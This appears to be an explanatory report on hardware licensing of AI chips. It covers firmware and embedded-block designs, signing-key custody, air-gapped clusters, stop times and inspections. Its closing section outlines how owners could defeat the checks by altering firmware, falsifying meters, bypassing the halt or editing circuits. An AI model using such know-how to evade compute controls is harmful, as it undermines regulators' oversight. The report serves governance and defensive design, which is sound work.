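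A block could check licences without cryptography by holding a long string of secret bits that the authority also has on file. In Petrie's example, the string has 10,000 bits. The nonce picks out 50 positions in the string, and a valid licence must give the bits at those positions. Each licence reveals up to 50 bits, so 100 licences over five years would reveal at most half the string. A forger who had collected them all would typically still have to guess 25 of the 50 bits in a new request. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possible answers at one guess a second would take just over a year.

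That estimate seems to overstate the protection, because the forger could wait for an easy request. Since the positions are random, about one request in 2,100 would leave no more than 13 bits to guess. If the forger could restart the process and get a new request every second, such a request would appear after about 36 minutes on average. Trying all 2^13 answers would then take less than two and a half hours. The block would need a much longer secret or a long enforced wait between requests to last five years.

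### A single hardened module

CNAS proposed a different design in January 2024. Every high-performance data-centre chip would contain a security module, hardened against attack, that stopped the chip from working unless its firmware and software were valid and up to date. Owners would therefore have to install a fix when somebody found a flaw, whereas the firmware design relies on the flawed firmware to enforce the update. The module would also check the chip's operating licence where the rules required one.

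CNAS judged that chips already had some of the necessary parts and that moderate effort would probably supply the rest. The hardest task would be protecting the module physically, first so that tampering left evidence and eventually so that it failed. CNAS estimated that leading firms could do this in 18 months to four years. Ansari reports that the same study estimated another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. The whole process would then take five and a half to eight years.

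*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines the technical options for flexHEG, the design with a secure processor beside each AI chip. All the chip's data would pass through the processor, which would sit inside a protective enclosure. Ansari notes that no one has published an estimate of how much this would slow the chip.

Ansari compares the enclosed processor with Petrie's scattered blocks. A single enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole system. The scattered blocks have no single point of failure, but they also have no protective boundary around them. Ansari favours adapting the chip's existing performance counters for domestic rules, where owners are likely to cooperate, and using enclosed processors to verify international agreements.

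| | Firmware design | Embedded blocks | CNAS security module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the check | Existing firmware | Thousands of circuits across the chip | One protected module |
| Works on chips already sold | Yes, if they have the security features | No | No |
| Main difficulty | One check to defeat, and little secure memory | Redesigning the chip around the blocks | Protecting the module from its owner |
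| Published time estimate | 3 to 6 months to develop | No specific figure; "years" for new hardware | 18 months to 4 years to develop |

In 2024, Petrie expected licensing to start in firmware and move to better hardware later, using the same licence files. His later design cannot use those files, because a firmware licence names a chip and can be signed in advance, while each embedded block needs a reply to its own nonce. The authority could keep its rules for deciding who gets a licence, but it would need new software to sign licences, and owners would need a new way to deliver them.

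### What exists so far

Several of the parts are in commercial use. Data-centre chips have secure boot and attestation, and the H100's documentation describes rollback protection. Researchers have published compact designs for the signature checker and the random-number generator that Petrie would put in each block. He calculated his transistor count by adding up these separate designs. The 2025 paper does not report a finished block or a test of one.

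No working version of either Petrie design is publicly known. Ansari's April 2026 survey gives embedded off-switches the same "requires R&D" rating as tamper-resistant meters. It also cites an earlier assessment by Barnett and colleagues that rated on-chip mechanisms low on readiness because nobody had shown a functional prototype. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (August 2026) includes a signed compute licence that a chip meters locally and that halts the device when it runs out. The licence is one component of a larger conceptual model, so the paper does not settle whether the hardware would work.

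FlexHEG has gone slightly further. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a blog post, reports that an early prototype was successfully demonstrated in November 2024, the same month that flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders of AI safety research. The post also says that the technology was not ready for deployment and that no flexHEG projects were active when it was written. Even a good flexHEG prototype would be only indirect evidence that Petrie's blocks would work, because the two designs put the check in different places.

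Critics mostly accept that a chip could check a licence, but doubt that the check would stop a determined owner from bypassing it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* says firmware licensing could be introduced fairly quickly but may be open to tampering by well-resourced actors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects that an emergency shutdown based on operating licences would need chips hardened during manufacture, and warns that mechanisms able to resist adversaries may be difficult to design. Petrie himself presents the firmware version as a partial solution that would make evasion unreliable or expensive.

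Outside researchers could begin some of the missing tests without a chip manufacturer's help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing protections against tampering on FPGAs, chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after purchase. Researchers could also run one of Petrie's blocks on an FPGA to check whether it rejects old licences and recovers properly from a power cut. But to test how 10,000 blocks would affect the speed or reliability of a real AI chip, a company such as Nvidia would have to include them in a new design.

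## Issuing licences and protecting the signing keys

A chip can check that a licence is genuine, but the licensing authority has to decide whether the chip's owner should have one. The authority needs a record of who owns which chips, a way to handle applications, and a signing key that nobody else can use. Petrie sketched a procedure in 2024 but left much of the administration open.

### The chip register

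The authority would need a register of each chip's device ID, owner and location. Otherwise it could not tell an honest application from one made with a stolen chip's ID. CNAS says any on-chip control needs a way to track ownership and, where required, inspections for tampering. New chips would be fairly easy to register, because the few companies that make them could report each chip's ID when they sell it.

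Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Their owners would have to report them, and a chip without licensing firmware runs whether or not it is registered. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that this gap lasts as long as the older chips remain useful. Developers are also learning to train one model on a mixture of chip types, so an owner could add old, unregistered chips to a licensed cluster and take a training run over a legal threshold without the regulator knowing.

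### From application to licence

In the firmware design, the chips' owner applies for a licence by sending their device IDs, and any other details the authority asks for, by email or through a web portal. Someone would have to check those details. Ansari describes checks that researchers have proposed for cloud companies' customers, modelled on the ones banks make. They cover who ultimately owns the customer, who its key staff are and what it plans to do. A licensing authority could ask the same questions and compare the device IDs with its register.

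Export officials already make similar decisions. *BIS's New 2026 License Review Process for AI Chips* (Yang and Shah, 2026) explains that the US Bureau of Industry and Security now considers exports of certain AI chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse. An export licence covers a shipment, but a chip whose operating licences each last 6.4 days would need about 57 a year. Officials could review each owner once and let software renew the licences until something changed, such as a sale or a failed inspection.

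After approval, the authority signs a licence file for each chip, with a higher number than that chip's previous licence. An owner who receives several files for the same chip has to load them in order. A chip that has accepted licence 12 will reject licence 11, so the owner loses the computing that licence 11 would have allowed.

Petrie would have chip manufacturers distribute the signed licence files from their existing servers, to spare the regulator the technical work. The manufacturers would not hold the signing key, so they could not approve a licence by accident. He would also not let them decide who gets a licence, because a company that refused its own customers would attract bad publicity. Each file works on only one chip, so the files need little secrecy and a courier would gain nothing by copying them, but losing them could leave a cluster idle. At an assumed 200 bytes each, licences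 for 100,000 chips would take up 20 megabytes, which fits on a memory stick.

The authority also records every licence it issues, so that it can assign the next licence number and see how much unused allowance an owner might be holding. To guard against stockpiling, Petrie proposes that the authority could ask for attestation reports showing that the chips had used their earlier licences before it signs more.

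### Requests that do not identify the chip

In the embedded design, the owner sends nonces instead of device IDs. A nonce is a random number that does not show which chip generated it, so it is hard to check against the register. An owner with approval for 1,000 chips could include nonces from smuggled chips, and the licences would work on them.

The authority could limit the abuse by signing only as many requests as the registered chips need. Each smuggled chip would then use up permission meant for a registered one. Alternatively, each chip could sign its nonces with its attestation key to prove where they came from. The register would then depend on a secret stored in the chip, which Petrie's main block design avoids. Anyone who extracted the key could pass off another chip's requests as coming from the registered chip, but they still could not forge a licence.

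### Sold, broken and missing chips

In the firmware design, a licence identifies a chip but not its owner, so a seller can hand over unused licences with the chip. The authority could require owners to report sales in advance and withhold new licences until it has checked the buyer. In the embedded design, unplugging a chip for delivery erases its allowances, so the buyer needs new licences immediately.

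Owners could hide illegal chip sales by reporting the chips as broken. If 5% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster failed each year, the owner could mix some false reports in with about 5,000 genuine ones. The simplest defence is to stop issuing licences for any device ID reported as broken. A smuggled chip would then work only until its existing licences ran out. O'Gara and colleagues list how to securely approve replacement chips for fixed-set pods as an open research question.

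Petrie proposes unannounced inspections to detect missing chips. If inspectors could not find a chip, the authority would stop licensing it, although a thief could still use any licences already issued for it. Reports from sellers could help between inspections. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chip Security Act as introduced by Senator Tom Cotton would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.

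### Theft and destruction of the signing key

All of this depends on keeping secret the private key that signs the licences. Anyone who stole it could license any chip that checks licences against the matching public key, including smuggled ones, for as long as they liked. A forged licence would look exactly like a real one, so the authority might not discover the theft until an inspector found chips running without licences on record. *Resourced Authority* concludes that whoever holds the signing key is the governing authority, and calls custody of the key "a first-class trust assumption, not an implementation detail".

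Destroying the key would prevent anyone from signing new licences, and every chip that relied on the key would stop once its owner's existing licences ran out. An attacker could therefore cripple a country's AI industry without physical access to any data centre.

Petrie recommends keeping the key in hardware security modules. These hardened devices store private keys and sign files internally, so the key never has to appear on an ordinary computer. Software companies can already buy a similar service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its *Cryptographic Signing of Licenses* describes how AWS signs software licences with a protected private key so that an application can check them offline.

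An intruder who could not extract the key from the module might still send it false licences to sign. The authority could detect this by comparing the number of signatures with the number of licences it had approved, unless the intruder had altered both records. The module's records would not include licences signed elsewhere with a copied key.

Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the signing keys in several places, with strict physical security at each, in case the originals are destroyed. Each backup gives a thief another target, but the thief would also need the means to decrypt it.

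### Quorum signing

Quorum signing protects against key theft and loss by requiring several key holders to act together. Petrie (2024) suggests that a group of regulators could sign each licence, either all of them or a fraction such as two-thirds. Under a two-thirds rule with three key holders, any two could issue a licence, so a thief would need two keys and the scheme would survive the loss of one.

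The table shows the effect, assuming that each key or copy has a 1% chance of theft and a separate 1% chance of destruction in a given year, that these events are independent, and that the copies are not encrypted.

| Arrangement | Chance that a thief can sign licences | Chance that nobody can sign licences |
|---|---|---|
| One key, one copy | 1% | 1% |
| One key, three copies | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Three keys, all needed | 0.0001% | 3% |
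| Three keys, any two needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Requiring several key holders to sign each licence would add less security if they shared a weakness. If three regulators bought the same model of security module, one flaw could expose all their keys. The regulators would also need to check applications separately, because if all three relied on one copy of the register, an attacker who altered it could obtain three genuine signatures.

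A quorum can work in two ways. Each key holder can attach a separate signature, and the chip must then store several public keys and count the valid signatures. Or each can hold a share of one private key, and the holders use their shares together to produce a single signature, which the chip checks as usual. The second method keeps the chip simple but makes signing more complicated. O'Gara and colleagues list systems for issuing licences jointly as a subject for further research. Choosing the key holders is a political matter, since any two of three could also block a licence by refusing to sign.

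Requiring a quorum to sign licences would not be enough to secure the firmware design. Petrie warns that anyone with the manufacturer's firmware key could make altered firmware look genuine, and that an employee could plant a back door. If one company could sign firmware alone, a thief who stole its key could remove the licence check without stealing any of the regulators' keys.

### Separate keys for batches of chips

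Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only one batch. If the authority divided a million chips into 20 batches, each key would control 50,000 chips. Based on the H100 figures given earlier, that is still enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 58 days. Smaller batches would limit the damage further but give the authority more keys to protect, and if all the keys were kept in the same module, one theft could still expose every batch.

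### Replacing a stolen or lost key

When the public key is in the firmware, the authority can replace it with the manufacturer's help. The authority creates a new key pair, and the manufacturer signs and releases firmware containing the new public key. Owners install it and prove they have done so, as with any other firmware fix. The authority then reissues any unused licences, because the updated chips will reject those signed with the old key.

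Updating the chips' firmware should work well after a signing key has been destroyed, because owners want their chips to run again. It works much less well after a theft, because somebody with the stolen key can keep licensing chips that have the old firmware and has a strong incentive not to update them.

An orderly change of signing key can take years. The most recent change to the internet's root key took more than two. That key underpins signatures on internet addresses, and the computers that look up those addresses hold the public half. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, first replaced the key in 2018, a year late because many operators had not prepared, as its *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) explains. For the second replacement, *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024), from IANA, the ICANN department that manages the root key, announced the new key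 in July 2024, and the key took over on 11 October 2026. By July 2026, more than 95% of the computers that reported their status had adopted it. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain-name registry, JPRS, reports that the change went to plan but affected some systems.

The method also depended on the old key being safe. Slides from DNS-OARC, a research group for operators of the address system, explain that the old key signs a set of keys that includes its replacement. Anyone who stole the old key could have tried to introduce a false replacement in the same way. A licensing authority would do better to send its new key in firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Internet software companies similarly often include new root keys in their regular updates, according to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

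Replacing a key is far harder in Petrie's embedded design, which builds the public key into the circuit. He chose this to reduce the risk that someone would set the wrong key after manufacture, by accident or on purpose. But it prevents the authority from changing the key later. If every copy of the private key were destroyed, the chips would be permanently disabled.

Manufacturers could wire in a spare public key, and the authority could store the matching private key somewhere else. That would guard against loss but not theft, because the chip would keep accepting licences signed with the stolen key. Even if the chip could receive an instruction to reject that key, the thief would not deliver it. If the keys are built in, the original circuit therefore has to require signatures from a quorum of them, so that a thief cannot issue licences with only one.

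An authority might need a new key even if nothing went wrong. ICANN had to create its latest key because it was upgrading its hardware security modules. A licensing authority with keys wired into chips would have to be able to move the matching private keys to new equipment for as long as the chips were in use.

### The signing load

The two designs differ greatly in how many signatures they need. The following figures are arithmetic from the published designs, not measurements. With one licence per chip every 6.4 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs:

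100,000 ÷ 6.4 ≈ 15,600 signatures a day

That is about one every five and a half seconds, a light load for a modern computer. Petrie's embedded design needs a licence for every block. With 1,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day, the load is:

1,000 × 1,000,000 × 2 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 23,000 signatures a second

With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would be about 231,000 a second.

Suppose one hardware security module could make 10,000 signatures a second, an illustrative round number. Three modules could then handle the 1,000-block design and 24 the 10,000-block design, not counting spares. Requiring a quorum of two regulators to sign every licence would double the number of modules. Restarts would cause surges, because every block needs a new licence when the power returns. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would send 100 million requests, which would occupy three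 modules for nearly an hour.

At these rates, people could not approve signatures one by one. The internet's root key is used so rarely that its custodians can meet in person each time. *Key change* (Branscombe 2026) shows one such ceremony in El Segundo, California. The custodians use the root key to approve other keys, which are used for daily signing. A licensing authority could likewise keep a master key offline and use it to approve working keys. But a chip would need some way to be notified that a working key had been stolen, and Petrie's main blocks have no permanent memory to record the notice.

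The authority could also reduce the load by signing requests in groups. A standard technique called a hash tree condenses 1,000 nonces into one short code, which the authority signs once. Each block then receives that signature and about ten other codes, which prove that its nonce was in the group. For a million chips, the load would fall from 23,000 signatures a second to 23. The blocks would need extra circuitry to check the codes. The authority would still have to receive and count every nonce, because an owner who prepared the code could include nonces from unregistered chips.

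## Running and stopping an air-gapped cluster under licence

After the authority signs a batch of licences, someone has to get them into a building with no network connection. Suppose the building holds 100,000 H100s that use the firmware design, and each licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, or 6.4 days. At the speeds assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take this cluster 29 days. The results below are calculated, not measured.

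### Carrying files across the air gap

In the firmware design, once staff have sent the authority the chips' device IDs, nothing more has to leave the site unless the authority asks for evidence. The licences arrive as a batch on a storage device.

Some companies already run similar exchanges for ordinary software. In a procedure published by the software company F5, *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments*, the isolated system produces a usage report, which staff move to a machine with internet access. That machine submits the report to F5 and receives a licence file for staff to take back. Cisco, which makes network equipment, offers a fully offline method in which customers copy and paste the information by hand, but for more than about 30 devices it recommends a disconnected licence server on the customer's premises. A cluster of 100,000 chips would need a similar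 server to pass each chip its own file. The authority would not have to trust this server, because each chip checks the signature itself, but a broken server could leave the whole cluster without licences.

A storage device can carry malicious software into the site along with the licences. The owner can reduce this risk by scanning the device on a separate machine and accepting only files of the expected size and format.

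Information can also leak out. Hiding data in a list of device IDs is difficult because an official can compare the list with the register, but random-looking nonces are harder to check. At Petrie's estimate of 10 kilobytes a chip, the cluster would send out about a gigabyte in each exchange, which could hold a great deal of source code or many passwords. Stealing a large model this way would be slow, since a trillion parameters at one byte each would take 1,000 exchanges, or 500 days at two a day.

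If an insider replaced real nonces with stolen data, no block would accept the resulting licences, and parts of the chips would halt. The thief would be safer adding extra entries, which the site could catch by counting them, or using chips whose nonce generator was altered during manufacture.

### Licence length and stop time

Short licences let the authority stop a cluster sooner, but they require more renewals, and a late delivery at any renewal could stop an honest owner's cluster. O'Gara and colleagues leave the best length open. Petrie suggests choosing the number of licences per chip so that owners have less paperwork but the authority can still halt the chips in an emergency.

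The stop time is longest when a chip has just loaded a licence as the authority stops signing new ones. The chip uses that licence in full, then any others its owner has saved:

longest stop time = licence length × (unused licences in hand + 1)

If each licence lasts 6.4 days and the owner holds four besides the one loaded, the cluster can run for up to 6.4 × 5, or about 32 days, after a refusal. An owner could start a 10^26 FLOP run on the day of the refusal and finish it. If the refusal came at a random moment, the loaded licence would be half used on average, so the cluster would stop after about 29 days on average, almost exactly the length of the run.

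The 32 days include only time when the cluster is running. Licences in the firmware design have no expiry date, so an owner could switch the cluster off after a refusal and use the four saved licences a year later. The authority therefore could not assume that the danger had passed after 32 calendar days.

Honest owners need saved licences to keep their chips running when no new licences arrive, but banned owners can use them in the same way. If the loaded licence is about to run out when deliveries stop, the saved licences keep the chips running for a period equal to the number saved times the length of each. The longest stop time is one licence length more than that. Shorter licences therefore let the authority stop the chips sooner while giving the owner the same protection against delay. The table compares licence lengths for an owner who must be able to run for two weeks without a delivery.

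| Licence length | Licences to keep in hand | Longest stop time | Share of a 10^26 FLOP run possible in that time | Signatures a day for the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14 | 15 days | 51% | 100,000 |
| 6.4 days | 3 | 26 days | 88% | 15,600 |
| 18 days | 1 | 36 days | All of it | 5,600 |
| 30 days | 1 | 60 days | All of it | 3,300 |

One-day licences look best here, and an ordinary computer could sign 100,000 a day. But the chip's small one-way memory may not have room to record a licence for every day of the chip's life. Even with one-day licences, an owner with a two-week reserve of licences could complete half the run after being banned, or finish it if it was already half done.

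The authority could avoid part of this problem by keeping the reserve itself. An official near the site could hold signed licences in a safe and release them only if the normal deliveries failed. That would protect the owner from a late courier without giving the owner a stockpile, but the official would have to guard the safe.

### Proof of use before renewal

A chip could provide the proof of use that Petrie proposes if its attestation report included the number of the last licence it accepted. Suppose the authority has issued licences up to number 16 and a chip reports that it last accepted number 12. Its owner has four unused licences. An authority that allowed only one unused licence at a time would wait until the chip had accepted number 16 before signing number 17.

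With that limit, the longest stop time falls from 32 days to 13, enough for 44% of the run, but the schedule is tighter. After a chip loads its last licence, its owner has 6.4 days to get a report out of the site and a new licence in, with no reserve until the new licence arrives.

Owners would find it difficult to fake proof of use as long as the chip's report was genuine. Submitting an old report would delay the next licence, because the lower number would make the owner's stock look larger. An owner also could not get replacements by inventing power cuts, because a chip that had really restarted would have accepted another licence and its report would show a higher number.

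In the nonce version, the only possible reserve is allowance already loaded into the chips, and a power cut would erase it. If the authority's office were out of service at the time, the whole cluster would stay idle until the office reopened.

### Restarts, repairs and late deliveries

Large clusters fail many times a day. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by engineers at Meta, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes, or 80 a day. Other figures are lower. The same paper reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a job that used about 32,000 chips. If each server held eight chips, that rate would mean about 29 interruptions a day at 100,000 chips. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites an estimate of one failure every 30 minutes at that size, or 48 a day. According to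 *FFTrainer* (2025), most common AI chips run for an average of 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. For 100,000 chips, that implies 24 to 30 chip failures a day, not counting faults in cables, memory drives or software.

Even the highest of these rates adds little to the demand for licences. If every failure cut the power to a server with eight chips, 80 failures a day would destroy the allowance on 640 chips. The owner would need 640 licences on top of the usual 15,600, an increase of 4%.

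Failures are not spread evenly, and each licence works on only one chip. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to just seven servers, an average of more than five each. A chip in one of these servers could use up four saved licences in a few days while nearly every other chip in the building still had plenty. If an authority issued the same number to every chip, it would either leave the unreliable ones short or give the reliable ones a stockpile. With proof of use, it could send extra licences only to the chips that had lost theirs.

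How the firmware treats a restart matters far more than the failure rate. After a fault, operators commonly restart the whole training job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model. Every boot uses up a licence in Petrie's firmware design, so if restarting the job also rebooted every chip, 80 failures a day would use up eight million licences daily. Each chip would use up its loaded licence and four saved ones in 90 minutes. The licensing firmware would therefore have to preserve each chip's remaining allowance when the software restarts but the power stays on.

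A power cut across the whole site would destroy an average of 3.2 days' allowance on every chip, equivalent to 11% of the 10^26 FLOP run. If each chip had four spare licences, the cluster could restart as soon as the power returned, leaving three per chip. Without spares, 100,000 chips would sit idle until a courier arrived, losing 2.4 million chip-hours a day.

Owners also need licences for spare chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM found hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI infrastructure, and that many of the failures required repair by the supplier. At those rates, the example cluster could lose the use of 2,000 to 5,000 chips in a month. Salpekar and colleagues keep some spares switched on to replace failed chips quickly, since finding a replacement from the general pool can take up to five minutes. A clock-cycle meter would count those idle spares at the full rate,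 so 2,000 of them would use about 310 licences a day.

Spares that are switched off use none of their allowance, but they add to the stockpile. If the owner had 5,000 of them with four saved licences each, their combined allowance would equal about 1.3 days' work by the whole cluster. The authority could issue one licence for each spare and send more after the spare went into service.

For longer interruptions, Petrie suggests planning other routes in advance, such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. An air-gapped site already depends on a courier, so it would need a second courier or a licence store nearby. If the authority was out of service, a second delivery route would not help, and the authority would need another office that could sign licences.

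### When one chip stops

In synchronous training, a single chip without a licence can hold up the whole cluster. At each step, all the chips work through a batch of data and combine their results before starting the next batch. If one chip drops out, the others cannot finish the step, and in most systems the whole job has to restart. Salpekar and colleagues report that a step takes about 20 seconds on average, and that a restart took up to 10 minutes at around 100,000 chips. With a failure every 18 minutes, only 8 of every 18 minutes went to training, or 44%.

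Licensing could add many more of these stalls. If one in every thousand licence files failed to load, 100 chips would halt in each 6.4-day period. Spread over that period, the halts would cause about 16 stalls a day, and the cluster would lose more than two and a half hours of training each day.

Even successful renewals could slow the job, because a chip in the firmware design halts before it looks for its next licence. Repairs would gradually put the chips on different renewal schedules, even if they all loaded their first licence together. If each pause lasted a tenth of a second and no two overlapped, the 15,600 daily renewals would hold up the cluster for 26 minutes a day. The designer could avoid this by letting a chip check its next licence before the current one runs out.

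Salpekar and colleagues developed a way to keep training when some chips fail. They divided 98,000 H100s into 12 groups, each with its own copy of the model. When they shut down one group, the other eleven continued after a short stall. Shutting down and restoring a group halted all training for about three minutes instead of ten. They calculate that this would raise useful training time from 44% to 80%. They could run only one short test at full size. In smaller tests on 256 chips, the interruptions caused fluctuations during training but no significant loss of quality in the finished model.

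With this kind of training, missing licences would disrupt honest owners less, but banned owners would benefit too. If an authority refused licences for only a few hundred chips, it might stall an ordinary synchronous job, but the owner could soon replace those chips with spares or continue without the groups they belong to. To stop the run, the authority would have to refuse licences for most of the cluster.

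Stalls also use up allowance, because licensed time keeps running while a chip waits. The chips in the Meta test each performed about 450 teraFLOP a second when working normally. At that speed, with useful training 80% of the time, the example cluster would take 32 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so an owner with a full stock of licences could only just finish it after a refusal. With useful training 44% of the time, the run would take 58 days, and the same licences would run out a little over halfway through. Better fault recovery would therefore let a banned owner do more training with the same stockpile.

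### Grace periods and reduced speed

A grace period would let a chip keep running after its allowance reached zero. Two days at full speed would protect the owner if a courier were slightly late, but would add two days to every stop time. An hour would give the owner time to save the model and shut down in an orderly way, while allowing only another 0.14% of the run. Even a sudden halt would typically destroy no more than about 33 minutes of work, because Salpekar and colleagues usually save a checkpoint that often, every 100 steps.

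The chip would have to record, in memory that survives a power cut, that it had used its grace period. Otherwise the owner could restart it every hour and never need another licence. The authority could also deduct the extra time from the next licence, so that honest owners gained no time overall.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows a severe slowdown instead of a shutdown. At the 1% speed RAND proposed, the owner could still retrieve files and test equipment, but the run would take eight years.

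A chip that slowed down when its licence expired could do more harm to an honest owner's training job than one that stopped. *MCCL* (2026) explains that complete failures are fairly easy to detect, while parts that keep working slowly can hold back a job for thousands of steps. If a chip at 1% speed did its full share of the work, a 20-second step could take more than half an hour. The chip would need to send a clear message that its licence had expired, so that the operator's software could remove it from the job. A slowdown on every chip at once would be easier to recognise, but the licences would rarely all expire together.

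### What the authority cannot see

A renewal request from an air-gapped site lists the chips that somebody wants to use. It does not show whether the chips are in the declared building, who is using them or what they are computing. A signed report can add the firmware version and the last licence number the chip accepted. The owner still chooses when to take the report off the site, and a chip that has moved to another country can sign the same report there.

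The unannounced inspections that Petrie proposes would fill part of this gap. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes how a chip inspection could work. The inspector picks chips at random from the owner's list, checks each one's serial number against the record to confirm that the owner has not sold it, then reads its logs and looks for physical damage. Shavit argues that signed reports alone are not enough, because a well-equipped owner could defeat the chip's security, but would find it very hard to hide the marks this left.

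The inspector could visit the data centre, or the owner could send the chosen chips to a neutral site after removing any storage that held secrets. An air-gapped operator might prefer to send the chips. Either way, disconnecting a chip would erase its allowance, and disconnecting a server would erase the allowances of all its chips, so the authority should replace the lost licences.

A fairly small random sample can reveal a large diversion. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have a 90% chance of discovering at least one missing chip by checking 230, and a 95% chance by checking 300. If only 100 were missing, they would have to check about 2,300 for a 90% chance. This difficulty in detecting small diversions seems acceptable for a scheme meant to prevent large training runs, since 100 chips would need about 80 years to perform 10^26 operations.

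If the owner said that missing chips were away for repair, inspectors would need to check them at the repair centre or ask the supplier for its records.

Shavit proposes that each chip save a snapshot of the model's weights at random times, about once every ten days, so that inspectors can later check the snapshots against the owner's records of its training runs. He calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, 60 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run of about 10^25 FLOP, the number rises to 771, because a smaller run uses fewer chips or less of their time. He assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. The guarantee covers only runs that reach about twice the legal limit.

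Neither of Petrie's licence designs saves such snapshots, so an inspector who examined 60 of the chips would learn only that those 60 were present and apparently intact. Adding snapshots would require more firmware and a way to find the model's weights in the chip's memory, but it would give the authority evidence about past training that a licence counter cannot provide.

Inspectors who choose chips only from the register will never pick an unregistered one. To find one, they would have to walk along the racks and check some of the machines there against the register. If the owner refused to let them in, the authority could withhold the next licences, but a cluster that already held four could keep running for up to 32 days.

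## How tampering could defeat the scheme, and what limits it

An owner who turns inspectors away could use the time alone with the chips to try to remove the licence check. O'Gara and colleagues explain that much of the past work on chip security aimed to protect users' secrets from other people. A licensing scheme has to resist tampering by the user, who can open the machine, practise on spare chips and spend months on the attempt. CNAS counts anyone who tries to get round a control as an adversary, including a company evading a regulation.

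### How hard the owner will try

CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much the owner would spend on an attack and how much the owner fears discovery. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) match protections to the two harder settings. Ansari similarly matches protections to attackers with different resources. The table combines their advice.

| Setting | How the owner behaves | Protection needed |
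|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Spends little and is very afraid of discovery | Signed firmware and secure boot |
| Covertly adversarial | Spends heavily, but only on attacks that might stay secret | Seals or packaging that show tampering, and inspectors to look at them |
| Openly adversarial | Spends very heavily and doesn't care who knows | Hardware that stays locked under attack or permanently disables itself |

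An owner can move from one setting to another. A government might accept inspections for years, then leave the agreement and openly attack its chips. Those chips would have only the protection built into them at the factory, so the designer has to plan for the worst setting they might end up in.

Petrie designed his embedded blocks mainly to resist a secret project with a budget of about $1 billion. He hopes they can also resist a state that openly attacks its own chips, which is harder. In both cases, he aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips.

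### The cost of repeating an attack

A licensing scheme can still work if an expert unlocks a few chips in a laboratory, but not if someone finds a method that works cheaply on thousands. At the speeds assumed earlier, ten unlocked H100s would need about 800 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ten thousand would need less than ten months, and could pass the EU's 10^25 threshold in 29 days.

The cost of the first success is a poor guide to that danger. The figures below are invented to show why.

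| | Cost to develop | Cost per chip | Total for 10 chips | Total for 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the licensing firmware | $50 million | $100 | $50 million | $51 million |
| Physical work on each chip | $1 million | $200,000 | $3 million | $2 billion |

Using the physical method at scale costs twice the budget of Petrie's secret project, so it may not be the greater threat it appears to be. It would also be slow, since a laboratory that spent one day on each chip would need 27 years to unlock 10,000.

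*Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, gives real examples of how research on one product can compromise many devices. Once researchers worked out how one make of contactless card functioned, the building locks and transport tickets that relied on it were no longer secure. Similar work on car keys led to a noticeable rise in car theft.

### What an attacker could defeat

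Altered firmware would remove the licence check, the meter and the halt. Secure boot and rollback protection are the main defences, but Petrie and Aarne warn that they don't stop every physical attack. On a chip without suitable protection, an electrical disturbance can make a failed signature check appear to pass. Circuits that detect such disturbances can help, but they wouldn't protect against a flaw in genuine, signed firmware, which an owner might exploit on every chip by running the same program.

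**A falsified meter** leaves the licence check in place but makes each licence last longer. If the meter recorded one cycle in ten, a 6.4-day licence would last 64 days. Under Petrie's proposal, the chip would discard its remaining allowance if its meters disagreed. Without this penalty, an owner could keep trying until the readings matched. The authority might also notice that a busy cluster of 100,000 chips was using about 1,560 licences a day instead of 15,600, though the owner could claim that most of the chips were switched off.

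**Bypassing the halt** lets the chip keep working after its allowance reaches zero. An owner might find programs that never trigger the check, or disable whatever stops the chip. The firmware design doesn't specify how the halt works or how it would be protected, while the embedded design builds the halt into circuits that the chip needs to function.

**Physical modification** of the circuits could defeat any of these parts. Petrie notes that the features on advanced AI chips are too fine for the most common circuit-editing tools. He also proposes putting duplicate counters in each block, so that a single edit would not be enough, and placing some blocks where tools cannot easily reach them, such as inside a stack of memory chips. These obstacles may weaken with time. O'Gara and colleagues report that the microscopes and editing tools are getting cheaper, and Anderson notes that even amateurs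 now rent equipment that only well-funded organisations once had.

Ansari worries more about **compromise in design or manufacture** than about physical attacks by states. A state laboratory could edit individual chips but could not realistically edit thousands, whereas one hidden change during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run. Having thousands of blocks would not protect against this if they all contained the change. A saboteur could also use the blocks to shut down honest owners' chips or leak their data, which Petrie lists preventing among his security goals.

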